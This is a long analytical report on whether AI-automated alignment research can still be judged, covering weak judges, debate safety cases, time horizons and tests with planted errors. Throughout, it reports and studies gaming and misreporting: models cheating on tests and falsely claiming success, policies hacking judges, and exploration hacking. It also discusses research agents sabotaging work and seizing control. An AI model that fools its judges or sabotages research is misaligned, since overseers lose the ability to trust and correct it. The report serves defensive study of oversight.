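Kinds of alignment research differ a lot in how much a judge can check. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and direct work. Empirical research involves designing and running experiments, given an idea of what alignment means. Conceptual research involves working out what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it. Direct work involves trying to make a particular model more aligned, for example by improving its training data.

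A weak judge is most useful for empirical research. It can read the code, repeat the experiment and check whether the data fit the stated explanation, and a wrong explanation often makes predictions that fail. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, compares much of this work to biology or physics, where people have a good record of recognising progress. Experiments on AI models are also much faster than experiments on animals or particles. However, Cotton-Barratt classes benchmark design as conceptual work. The same people often do both the design and the empirical work, and the design is often harder. The research agents that outscored people on benchmarks had therefore automated the part that a weak judge can check most easily.

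A judge can do many small, useful tasks in direct work, such as reading thousands of training examples to flag those that reward cheating, or watching a model's behaviour during training. RLAIF is a form of automated direct work. People can inspect a sample of the judge's decisions, but the judge may approve every change without knowing whether the changes together produce an aligned model. Cotton-Barratt suggests that developers might be better at making models aligned than at measuring how aligned they are. In that case, following their best guess about how to train a model could work better than optimising the best available measure of alignment.

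Conceptual research is the hardest kind for a weak judge to check. Carlsmith defines it as research on questions that neither experiments nor formal proof can settle by the time somebody needs an answer. Philosophy and long-range forecasting are examples, and disagreements in those fields can last for generations. Relativity doesn't count, even though it was a conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could test its predictions. Carlsmith doubts that debate would let even a giant team of average crowdworkers evaluate new research in string theory. Human experts could be in the same position with superhuman research.

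Models can judge conceptual arguments to some extent. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) collected 1,461 arguments against short texts on philosophy, decision theory and the risks of AI, and had experts rate them. Epoch AI explains that a model's score on this test is the correlation between its ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because experts disagree, the highest realistic score is about 85. The full index adds tests of consistency and of reasoning about decisions. In August 2026, the leading model scored 73.6 on the full index, where the realistic maximum is about 91, and the best scores had been rising steadily since late 2024.

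Weaker judges rank these arguments less accurately. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026), Qwen 3.6-27B made about twice as much error as Claude Opus 4.8, and it was particularly bad at recognising worthless arguments written by models. It gave a score of at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written arguments that experts had rated at 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 10% of equally poor arguments written by people. This comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers had used model judges to filter the model-written arguments, which favoured those that such judges overrate. But training an automated researcher would apply the same kind of selection much more strongly.

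Training Qwen on a few hundred expert ratings closed about half of its gap with Opus. In the same test, Qwen no longer gave any of the worthless arguments a score of 0.9 or more. The improvement remained when the researchers reworded the arguments, so the model had not just memorised particular phrases. But the test measures agreement with experts rather than correctness, and one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the arguments.

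### How strong are the replies?

Leike answers doubts about whether people can judge alignment research by arguing that, if they can't, human research is in trouble too, because someone who solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone else to use the solution. Bowkis and colleagues agree that human research contains undetected errors, and they do not measure how much worse AI research would be.

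Human research may be a poor standard of safety, but automation could still remove some of the checks it has. A reviewer usually has good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer, and so can focus on honest mistakes. Separate groups of people also make somewhat different mistakes and criticise one another, whereas much of an automated programme might consist of copies of one model.

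Another reply is that partial checks are still useful. Suppose that, out of 100 research reports, 20 have faulty code and another 10 have sound code but draw an unjustified conclusion. If a judge catches 18 of the reports with faulty code and nothing else, 82 reports remain, of which 12 are flawed. The share of flawed reports falls from 30% to about 15%. But ten of the 12 remaining flaws are unjustified conclusions, which the judge can't detect, so a developer who treats its approval as support for the conclusions will be overconfident. If the judge's verdicts also serve as rewards, they give the agents an incentive to improve their code but not their conclusions.

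Leike now relies partly on this reply. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that his team spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He thinks automated research may not have to wait for a solution, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas of alignment. Where models lack the judgement to choose good experiments, they could try many, keep the interesting results, and repeat those to check that they are real. Repetition is a good way to catch lucky results and coding errors, but it is less useful against a wrong interpretation, because copies of the same model may all misread the result in the same way.

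The most hopeful reply is that good judgement may carry over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. Models have become good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can judge writing fairly well and so could train models on it directly. They consider the harder task of designing experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Developers can't easily score such designs, so they might instead train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. This could teach the agent a lot about how models behave, but if those tests don't measure honesty, the agent may become very good at predicting something else.

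A small number of ratings improved Qwen's judgement of arguments it had not seen, which is mildly encouraging. But those arguments came from the same collection as the rated ones, and experts could rate them. Nobody has yet trained a model to produce arguments that this judge rates highly, and the researchers expect reward hacking to be a major problem when somebody does. Even in his optimistic 2022 essay, Leike wanted people to keep evaluating what models do, with AI assistance, rather than rely on generalisation.

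## Is there a stage at which models can do the research and can still be judged?

Handing alignment research to AI systems is safe only if the models are good enough to do helpful research and the available judges can still tell when it is wrong. The usefulness threshold is the ability at which a model's research becomes worth having, and the judging limit is the ability beyond which a judge can no longer assess that research. Between them is a window in which developers could give the model real work and still check it.

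There may be no stage at which models can do the research and still be judged, because a model may have to outthink every available judge before it finds anything that people could not have found themselves. In his 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith describes a similar "sweet spot", a stage at which AI systems can greatly strengthen safety work while people can still stop them from seizing control. Being able to judge the work is a separate requirement, because a model could be easy to contain and still write research that nobody can evaluate.

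Models that are too weak to do the research should be less dangerous than models that are too strong to be judged. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if the agents and their human colleagues fail to find a way to align the next model, the developers will know it. With models too strong to judge, the developers could wrongly believe they had succeeded. But weak models can also hand in failed work that looks finished. The same paper cites tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

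### Different windows for different work

A model crosses the usefulness threshold for some kinds of research before others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in November about its own agents. The agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but at only 25% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). The success rates differ by about a factor of three, even though these are all technical tasks inside one company.

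The gap between coding and judgement matters more here. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations and had its staff score the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two descriptions don't quite agree, but either way these models are roughly at the threshold of being useful for designing evaluations, long after they passed it for writing code. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is much like what a judge of conceptual research would have to do.

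Training helps explain the difference. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result, so models improve fastest at the tasks where a judge is least needed.

This could leave no period in which models can do a whole research project and judges can still check it. Suppose models become useful at running experiments in year one and at choosing them in year three, but judges lose the ability to follow the experiments in year two. Judges might be able to check each skill for a time, but never both in the same year. People can choose the questions themselves for a while, as they did in Anthropic's two studies of automated researchers. How much this speeds up alignment research depends on whether running experiments or choosing them holds the field back.

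### When would developers hand over?

In its 2023 announcement *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI aimed for this window. It planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on a very large scale to help align more capable systems. It gave itself four years and promised a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. It planned to use AI assistance to supervise tasks that are hard for people to evaluate, to search automatically for bad behaviour, and to test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether its methods caught them. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in 2024, after both of its leaders left.

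A human-level model is attractive as a researcher because human experts should be able to follow its work. But a model with uneven abilities may never be at human level in all the relevant skills at once. By the time its judgement matches an expert's, its code and mathematics could be well beyond what the expert can check.

OpenAI still has a version of the goal. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The 46% success rate on much shorter tasks is a reason not to read too much into the word "intern", since a system can do some tasks that take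 days and still fail at many that take hours.

Joshua Clymer's essay *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025) is about a later step, when developers stop relying on their own oversight and defer to AI agents on safety. Roughly, he wants the agents to be at least as capable and trustworthy as the human researchers they replace, and to stay trustworthy as they work for longer and build their successors. Developers would then need to use the window to collect enough evidence about the agents to trust them afterwards, but they wouldn't need to finish alignment research in it. A short window might be enough if good behaviour on work people can check predicts good behaviour on work they can't.

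In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith also looks for AI systems that do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He says people can trust research because they have examined it or because they trust the process that produced it. He prefers to automate empirical research first, since it is easier to evaluate, and then use the results to make conceptual research safer to automate. The plan fails if those results come too late, or if the empirical work never produces a way to judge conceptual arguments.

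Bowkis and colleagues outline a plan in which people hand over the main responsibility once agents outperform them at every relevant alignment task. This is a demanding condition because the models' abilities are so uneven. They also require that, if the next model will do alignment research too, its safety assessment estimate whether people will be able to assess that research well enough to judge the model after it. Developers would have to make this prediction before they reach the point where people can no longer judge new models.

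### Hubinger's case that the hard part is still ahead

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment work, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) that the good behaviour of existing models was weak evidence about later ones. He thought existing models were mostly well aligned, but said that people could still read their output and tell whether it was acceptable, so nobody had yet had to supervise a system whose work they couldn't follow. All of the encouraging evidence therefore came from models below what this report calls the judging limit.

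His other reason is that a model can learn the wrong goals and still behave well in training. Hubinger was particularly worried about reinforcement learning on long, open-ended tasks in the real world. Gaining resources and influence helps with almost any such task, so training that rewards success could favour models that seek them. A useful automated researcher would have to complete long projects, and the obvious way to teach it to do so is to train it on them. If Hubinger is right, the training that takes a model past the usefulness threshold could also make it less safe to rely on.

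This argument is about what training might select for, and evidence from models in 2025 hadn't shown that it would happen. Still, it counts against treating a clean record as sufficient reason to hand the research over to models. Clymer's approach is the most vulnerable to it, because it relies on trust that models earn while people can still check their work.

### How far behind would the judge be?

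METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

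At that rate, even a recent judge is a long way behind. If the judge is *L* months older than the judged model and horizons double every *D* months, then

judged model's horizon / judge's horizon = 2^(*L*/*D*)

For a six-month lag, the ratio of the model's horizon to the judge's is 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. A judge six months behind a model with a 27-hour horizon would therefore have a horizon of about 8.5 hours. If the trend continued for another year, the model's horizon would be about 270 hours and the judge's about 86. The ratio would be the same, but the judge would be assessing nearly seven working weeks of research instead of a few days.

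The ratio between the two models' horizons is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis with the uncertainty about human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would put the six-month ratio between about 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off, but that error would affect the judge and the judged model alike.

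It is less clear what a ratio of 3.2 means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks taking 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A judge with a third of the judged model's horizon might be almost as capable or much less capable, depending on how long the two horizons are.

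### Why a long horizon doesn't make a good judge

Time horizon measures a model's ability to do tasks, and checking work may take much less effort than doing it. The NeurIPS reviewers in Leike's example needed about 1% of the time the authors had spent. By that standard, a judge with an 8.5-hour horizon could easily check 27 hours of research, so the ratio could understate how well the judge can check the research.

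Other differences, however, suggest that horizons overstate how well models can judge. A horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That success rate is respectable for writing a program, but for a yes-or-no verdict it is no better than a coin toss. METR's headline figures also come from tasks whose answers can be checked, and the results on philosophical arguments suggest that models are weaker on questions without checkable answers, where a judge is needed most. A judge also faces persuasion from the policy in training, which a programming task doesn't involve. The experiments on judge hacking found that a judge that was more accurate on ordinary answers could be easier to exploit.

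Real work is also harder than the benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on models' performance inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. Naam converted the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of taking them directly from METR's tests. He discusses the objections that the index may not be the ideal measure and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Even if the true gap were a tenth as large, a developer shouldn't assume that a judge with a 27-hour horizon can follow 27 hours of ordinary research.

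None of this improves the estimate of the judging limit. A better estimate would require directly measuring how often older and newer judges catch errors in different kinds of research.

### How much time do the forecasts leave?

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

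The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions largely because of this. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. Before this update, even the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

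If this forecast is right, developers have about a year to find out which judges work. That is very little time for a problem on which Leike wrote that his own team made little progress for much of 2025. The forecast is more worrying than an extrapolation of coding ability because it also covers research judgement. One of its methods extends the trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, and predicts a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. If taste improves that quickly, models could go from barely useful at designing evaluations to better than their human reviewers within months.

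The evidence is hard for outsiders to assess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors. Naam thinks such forecasts are badly wrong, and reports that OpenAI's horizon on internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. But he has hardly any data from Anthropic, and METR assessed only Anthropic, so Naam and METR could both be right about the companies they studied.

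Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). Limited computing power for experiments could still slow progress down. The date of full automation mostly affects when models can first do the harder kinds of research, while the acceleration afterwards affects how long their work can still be judged. An early start might be manageable if that period ended slowly, but a period of only a few weeks would be of little use to human researchers, whatever year it came in.

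### Would slowing down help?

Suppose a model becomes useful for some kind of research at a horizon of 10 hours, and a particular judge can no longer follow its work at 80 hours. That is three doublings, or about 11 months at the present rate. Halving the pace of progress would give developers nearly 22 months. These limits are invented, but halving the pace would double the time between any two limits, as long as the model becomes useful before the judge fails. If the judge fails first, slowing down only delays the problem.

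A slower pace also reduces the gap for a judge of a given age:

| Judge's lag | Ratio if horizons double every 7.2 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 12 months | 3.2 | 10 | 102 |

Lifland and colleagues go further and argue for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. There has been some movement toward a pause. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, Anthropic has put off training its next model and introduced a two-week wait before AI self-improvement, and OpenAI has also called for a slower pace without committing to specific measures. Two weeks is about an eighth of a doubling time,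 so the wait alone would hardly change the figures in the table.

The main argument for continuing is that models can't help with alignment research until they are capable enough to be useful. OpenAI says it is pursuing automated research partly because it hopes this could help to solve alignment, though it doesn't treat that as a reason for rapid self-improvement. If developers pause before models are any good at designing evaluations, that work will be left to people, who have not solved it so far. A developer that slows down alone may also lose influence to less careful competitors, which is why advocates of a pause want everyone to join. The best time to slow down would be when models are already useful and a judge can still check them, but developers may not recognise that moment.

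Slowing down also helps only if people use the extra months to try to raise the judging limit, for example by testing judges on harder research or collecting expert ratings to train them.

### Keeping the judge close behind

Another option is to let the judge improve along with the model. If a judge could reliably assess models with up to four times its own horizon, it could stay two doublings behind, or about seven months, and the window would remain open indefinitely. A single company could do this without anyone else's agreement. The approach assumes that the tolerable ratio stays the same as both models improve. One reason to doubt this is that better judges gained little on the hardest mathematics problems.

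Developers also need time to establish that a judge close in capability to the judged model can be trusted. If testing a new judge takes four months, the newest models will have about 2.2 times its horizon by the time it can be used. If progress were twice as fast, the ratio would be 4.7. Automating the tests would shorten the delay, but developers would then be relying on AI systems to establish that the judge can be trusted. A judge only slightly older than the judged model also probably comes from the same family and shares some of its blind spots.

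Developers could instead keep using an older model whose research judges can still follow, even after a newer one appears. Running many copies of it could make up for some of the lost ability. Bowkis and colleagues describe the hope that, if each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, the older one can do the extra research needed to align the new one. Chen and colleagues' experiment with Claude Sonnet 5 is mildly encouraging, because a slightly weaker model improved the alignment of a stronger one on measured failures. If aligning the next model takes an idea that the older one can't produce, more copies may not help, and developers would have to choose between waiting and using a researcher they can no longer judge.

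## What evidence would tell success from a failure nobody has noticed?

Suppose a developer hands some of its alignment research to AI agents. Six months later, the judge has approved most of their reports, benchmark scores are rising, and other AI reviewers agree with the judge. The developer would see these results if oversight were working, but also if the agents had learned to satisfy the judge, the benchmarks measured the wrong thing, and the reviewers missed the same errors as the judge.

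### Evidence that fits both cases

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much an observation helps to separate two explanations:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the observation if oversight is working, divided by its chance if oversight is failing unnoticed. A ratio near 1 hardly changes the odds, however encouraging the observation looks. The figures in this table are invented to show the effect:

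| Observation | Chance if oversight works | Chance if it is failing unnoticed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge approves most reports | 95% | 90% | 1.06 |
| Benchmark scores improve | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| AI reviewers agree | 80% | 60% | 1.33 |
| The system passes a test that a failing one would usually fail | 80% | 10% | 8 |

If the probability that oversight works starts at 50%, the approvals, benchmarks and agreement together raise it to 63%, even if they are independent. Passing the test in the last row would by itself raise it from 50% to 89%, and failing would lower it to 18%.

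Collecting more approvals from the judge doesn't help much to tell success from an unnoticed failure. An agent that has learned to satisfy the judge will probably do so again with its next report, so 100 approvals are not 100 independent pieces of evidence. Rising approval can even be a bad sign. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model against a lone judge, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

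The likelihood ratio for agreement among AI reviewers can be calculated from real data. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Over 1,000 questions, the models' majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time. All nine agreed on 319 questions and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). If their errors had been independent, they would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed. The models were unanimous in 40% of the cases where their majority verdict was right and 10% of those where it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 4.

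Kohli also calculates how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above about 2.6. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, which would make the panel look worse than it was. But nobody had trained a model to win these judges' approval, and an agent trained to do so would produce more cases in which all nine were wrong.

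### A safety case built on debate

Engineers who want to show that a system will be safe where people plan to use it set out their reasoning and evidence in a safety case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It spends perhaps 12 hours on a question that would take a person one or two weeks, then sends back a report, and the developers reset the datacentre.

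The argument rests on four claims:

- debate training has made the agent good at the debate game;
- an agent that is good at this game is mostly honest;
- the agent stays honest while it is in use;
- the setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so a sincere mistake counts against the agent as well as a lie.

**Skill at the game.** The developers would have to show that neither debater could win noticeably more by playing differently. Stable rewards aren't enough evidence, because the debaters may have settled on a mediocre strategy. Kenton and colleagues ran a more informative check, matching each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Both debaters improved at first. After about 40% of training, the win rates were fairly stable and showed no clear sign of the debaters cycling between strategies.

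Those results suggest that the debaters had stopped improving, but a better strategy might still exist. An agent could also avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues admit that they don't know how to rule this out reliably. One of their ideas is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic against it. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, the proposer probably had no serious weakness for the critic to exploit.

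To connect winning a debate with being right, Buhl and colleagues imagine an exhaustive debate that explores every possible argument and counterargument, with a judge ruling on each. Their argument requires that an actual debate reach the same answer as the exhaustive one, and that this answer be right.

Soon after the sketch appeared, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the proof it had anticipated about prover–estimator debate, which strengthens the case that an actual debate can match the exhaustive one. The proof requires stable arguments. To defend a change to a program, for instance, the prover would need enough tests for the case to survive doubts about any one of them. But when Guan and Hou trained small models with this protocol, the models learned very little.

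There is less evidence that the exhaustive debate would be right. A debater could use the same word in different senses in two branches of an argument, and a judge who saw only one branch would not notice. Judges must also be free of large systematic errors. The judge in the sketch is a model that imitates people, so the developers have to limit the people's errors and the model's errors in imitating them. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts. The rhetorical devices that Liu and colleagues tested on people exploit systematic errors of this kind.

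To keep the agent honest in use, the developers would continue to run debates on its answers and retrain it on the results, so that it could not drift far from what it learned. Kenton and colleagues saw stable accuracy during long debate training, which is mildly encouraging, but they used the same kind of problem throughout, and a research agent would meet new kinds. Retraining also can't correct errors that the judge misses.

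**Tolerance of errors.** Buhl and colleagues suppose that effective sabotage needs some minimum number of bad actions, and that the agent is unlikely to take that many before the reset. Suppose sabotage takes 10 bad actions, and a run contains 200 actions with an average error rate of 1%. If errors are independent, about one run in 25,000 will contain 10 or more. But the average would also be 1% if the agent made no errors in 19 runs out of 20 and made errors in 20% of its actions in the other. Almost every bad run would then contain at least 10 errors, so about one run in 20 would contain enough for sabotage. An average error rate is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the developers also know how errors cluster.

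This claim also fits some kinds of research better than others. A flawed paper on training efficiency may do little harm by itself, but an overall safety assessment leads to a single decision about whether to deploy a model, and getting it wrong could be catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues restrict their argument to settings where a few errors can't do great damage. Even there, they say the argument is "not strong with current techniques".

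*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this kind of safety case based on established safety engineering. Engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after developers have built it. Following the engineers' practice would mean choosing the tests and deciding how to respond to bad results before handing over any research.

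### Watching the judge during training

One informative test is to track the judge's accuracy against hidden correct answers while the policy trains. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, and also used the answers to find that two plausible safeguards didn't work. Hacking happened faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it assessed one. When the policy had to set out its solution in numbered steps, its accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly.

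When research has no answer key, a developer could mix in some questions with known answers. With 400 of these at each stage of training, a measured accuracy of 84% would have a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so a fall to 74% would be obvious. With 50, the margin would be about 10 points, and the same fall might be due to chance.

How fast a judge's score declines may matter more than where it starts. When Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge was given a reply from the proposer, its score started lower than the normal judge's but declined at about the same rate. This may explain why training against the weakened judge worked almost as well.

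The hidden questions with known answers have to look like the rest, or the policy could learn to behave well only on them. Answer keys can also be wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debates about a coding benchmark revealed tests that did not match their tasks. When the judge disagrees with the key, the disagreement is worth investigating before anyone blames the judge. Steady accuracy on questions with known answers also doesn't rule out hacking on fuzzier questions.

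### Checking the judge before use

The same paper proposes checking, before relying on a judge, whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. In the three pairings that met both conditions, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers after a debate than after consultancy, while rejecting about the same share of right ones. On code, a second consultant did not produce the same benefit as a critic, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

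The researchers measured verification by reading the judges' verdicts, but a judge can write out a check and still copy the critic's conclusion. Mixing deliberately false critiques with true ones would reveal more. A judge that only copies will accept both at similar rates, while one that verifies will reject most of the false ones. The false critiques should include some from a critic trained to mislead this judge, since unintentional errors may be easier to spot.

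### Questions that experts can settle

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight on tasks that are easy for experts to judge but hard for non-experts. Non-experts would use a protocol such as debate to assess a set of research reports, and experts would then say which reports were sound. If the protocol works, its users should approve fewer flawed reports than people working without it, without rejecting many more sound ones. If it only makes reports more convincing, they will approve more reports of both kinds.

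The debate experiments with human judges are a start, but they tested short factual claims. In one of them, Carro and colleagues also tested whether people learned anything they could apply elsewhere, by having some participants read a debate and then answer a different question on the same subject. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change was not statistically significant. A reviewer who can follow a debate about one experiment may therefore be no better at judging the next one.

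If experts share a mistake, as physicists once did about the aether, a test that scores non-expert judges by their agreement with experts will count repeating that mistake as success. The test also measures the gap between non-experts and experts, which may differ from the gap between experts and a superhuman researcher. Repeating it with progressively less expert judges would show whether the protocol helps less as the gap widens.

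### Research the model cannot have read

Completed research can also supply hidden answers if it appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the notes, code and meeting records from a finished project and comparing how well it continues the work with how well people did. Weaker models with earlier cutoffs could be tested on more research.

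*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) took this approach, testing whether a system could predict which research ideas would work better. Each of the 1,585 test examples included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's cutoff. On a separate set of 35 ideas that researchers had tried out, the system was right 63.6% of the time. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so this is some evidence of research judgement, but the set is small.

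A judge's confidence also needs to indicate when it might be wrong. *SciPredict* (2026) tested how well models and human experts could predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. Models were right 14–26% of the time and experts about 20%. But the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on results they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their confidence. A developer could act on the confident verdicts of a judge like the experts and send the rest for further checks, but couldn't use the models' confidence this way.

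Cutoff dates are an imperfect safeguard. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, point out that companies do not guarantee that later stages of training excluded newer text. A model can also predict a result correctly without being able to interpret it.

### Planted errors

Developers can create their own ground truth by planting errors in good papers. Xi and colleagues made 713 versions of machine-learning papers, each with an error that undermined a main claim. The best model in 2025, GPT-5, located 39.1% of the errors when allowed ten guesses per paper.

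Newer models have done better on similar tests, though the papers and scoring differ. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71, and 11 AI reviewing set-ups found 93 between them. The seven that none of them found were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported every measure they took. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that the strongest reviewers caught 57–73% of subtle planted errors in astrophysics and machine learning papers, while the weakest caught under 5% of even blatant errors.

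A high detection rate means little if the reviewer objects to everything. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and Litvak did not check how many were justified. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites an experiment by Chelate and Heuer in which AI reviewers caught planted flaws almost every time but also flagged 17–50% of correct scripts.

Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of flawed papers and wrongly flags 30% of sound ones. A sound paper is then 2.3 times as likely to pass as a flawed one. If 40% of the papers are flawed before review, 22% of those that pass will be flawed. That is an improvement, but not enough to rely on a single review.

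Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites a 2025 study by Son and colleagues in which no model found more than 21.1% of the serious errors in published work. Litvak suggests using planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain, though this doesn't work for a type of error that nobody finds. If reviewers find only 10% of the planted errors of some type, there may be ten times as many real errors of that type as they report.

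Reviewers can also look for real errors directly if they have more than the finished paper. *FARS* (2026) describes a system that writes research papers automatically. People checked its papers against the code, logs and raw outputs, and 44% of their 282 reviews described at least one integrity failure, most commonly a badly designed experiment. This suggests that the 40% in the example above is plausible for present systems.

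Experimental design should be tested separately, since a judge may find every coding error and still approve an experiment that can't answer the question. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took 1,858 experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and introduced one flaw into a copy of each, typically changing only 2% of the text. Models had to choose the sounder design in each pair, and got credit only if they chose it in both orders. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of the pairs and Opus 4.6 on 43%, where guessing would give 25%.

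About 14% of the pairs may be faulty, which could account for some of these errors. But the task was easier than ordinary reviewing because the models knew that one design in each pair was worse. When they made mistakes, they tended to favour flawed designs that looked more specific, more transparent or more conventional, and an agent could learn to imitate those qualities.

All these tests examine papers or designs separately. Bowkis and colleagues propose hiding errors across a whole body of research and having a second team, helped by AI agents, try to find them. To cover correlated papers, the errors should include a false assumption that many papers share, even though each paper reports its results accurately. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in any paper could still fail this test by giving an overconfident safety estimate.

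### How many clean trials are enough?

A developer might run a judge or agent through many trials and find no failures at all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

as the upper limit with 95% confidence. After 300 clean trials, the limit is 1%. If the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. To support a limit of 0.01%, the developer would need 30,000 clean trials.

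If each trial were one of Buhl and colleagues' 12-hour runs, 300 trials would take a single datacentre 150 days, and 30,000 would take about 41 years. Someone would also have to establish whether each report was right, and tests with planted errors show that reviewers often miss mistakes. If the checks catch a share *d* of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials with no detected failures becomes 3 / (*n* × *d*). With 300 trials, that limit is 1.4% if the checks catch 70% of failures, and 10% if they catch only 10%. Trials with no detected failures give no limit on the rate of failures that the checks can never detect.

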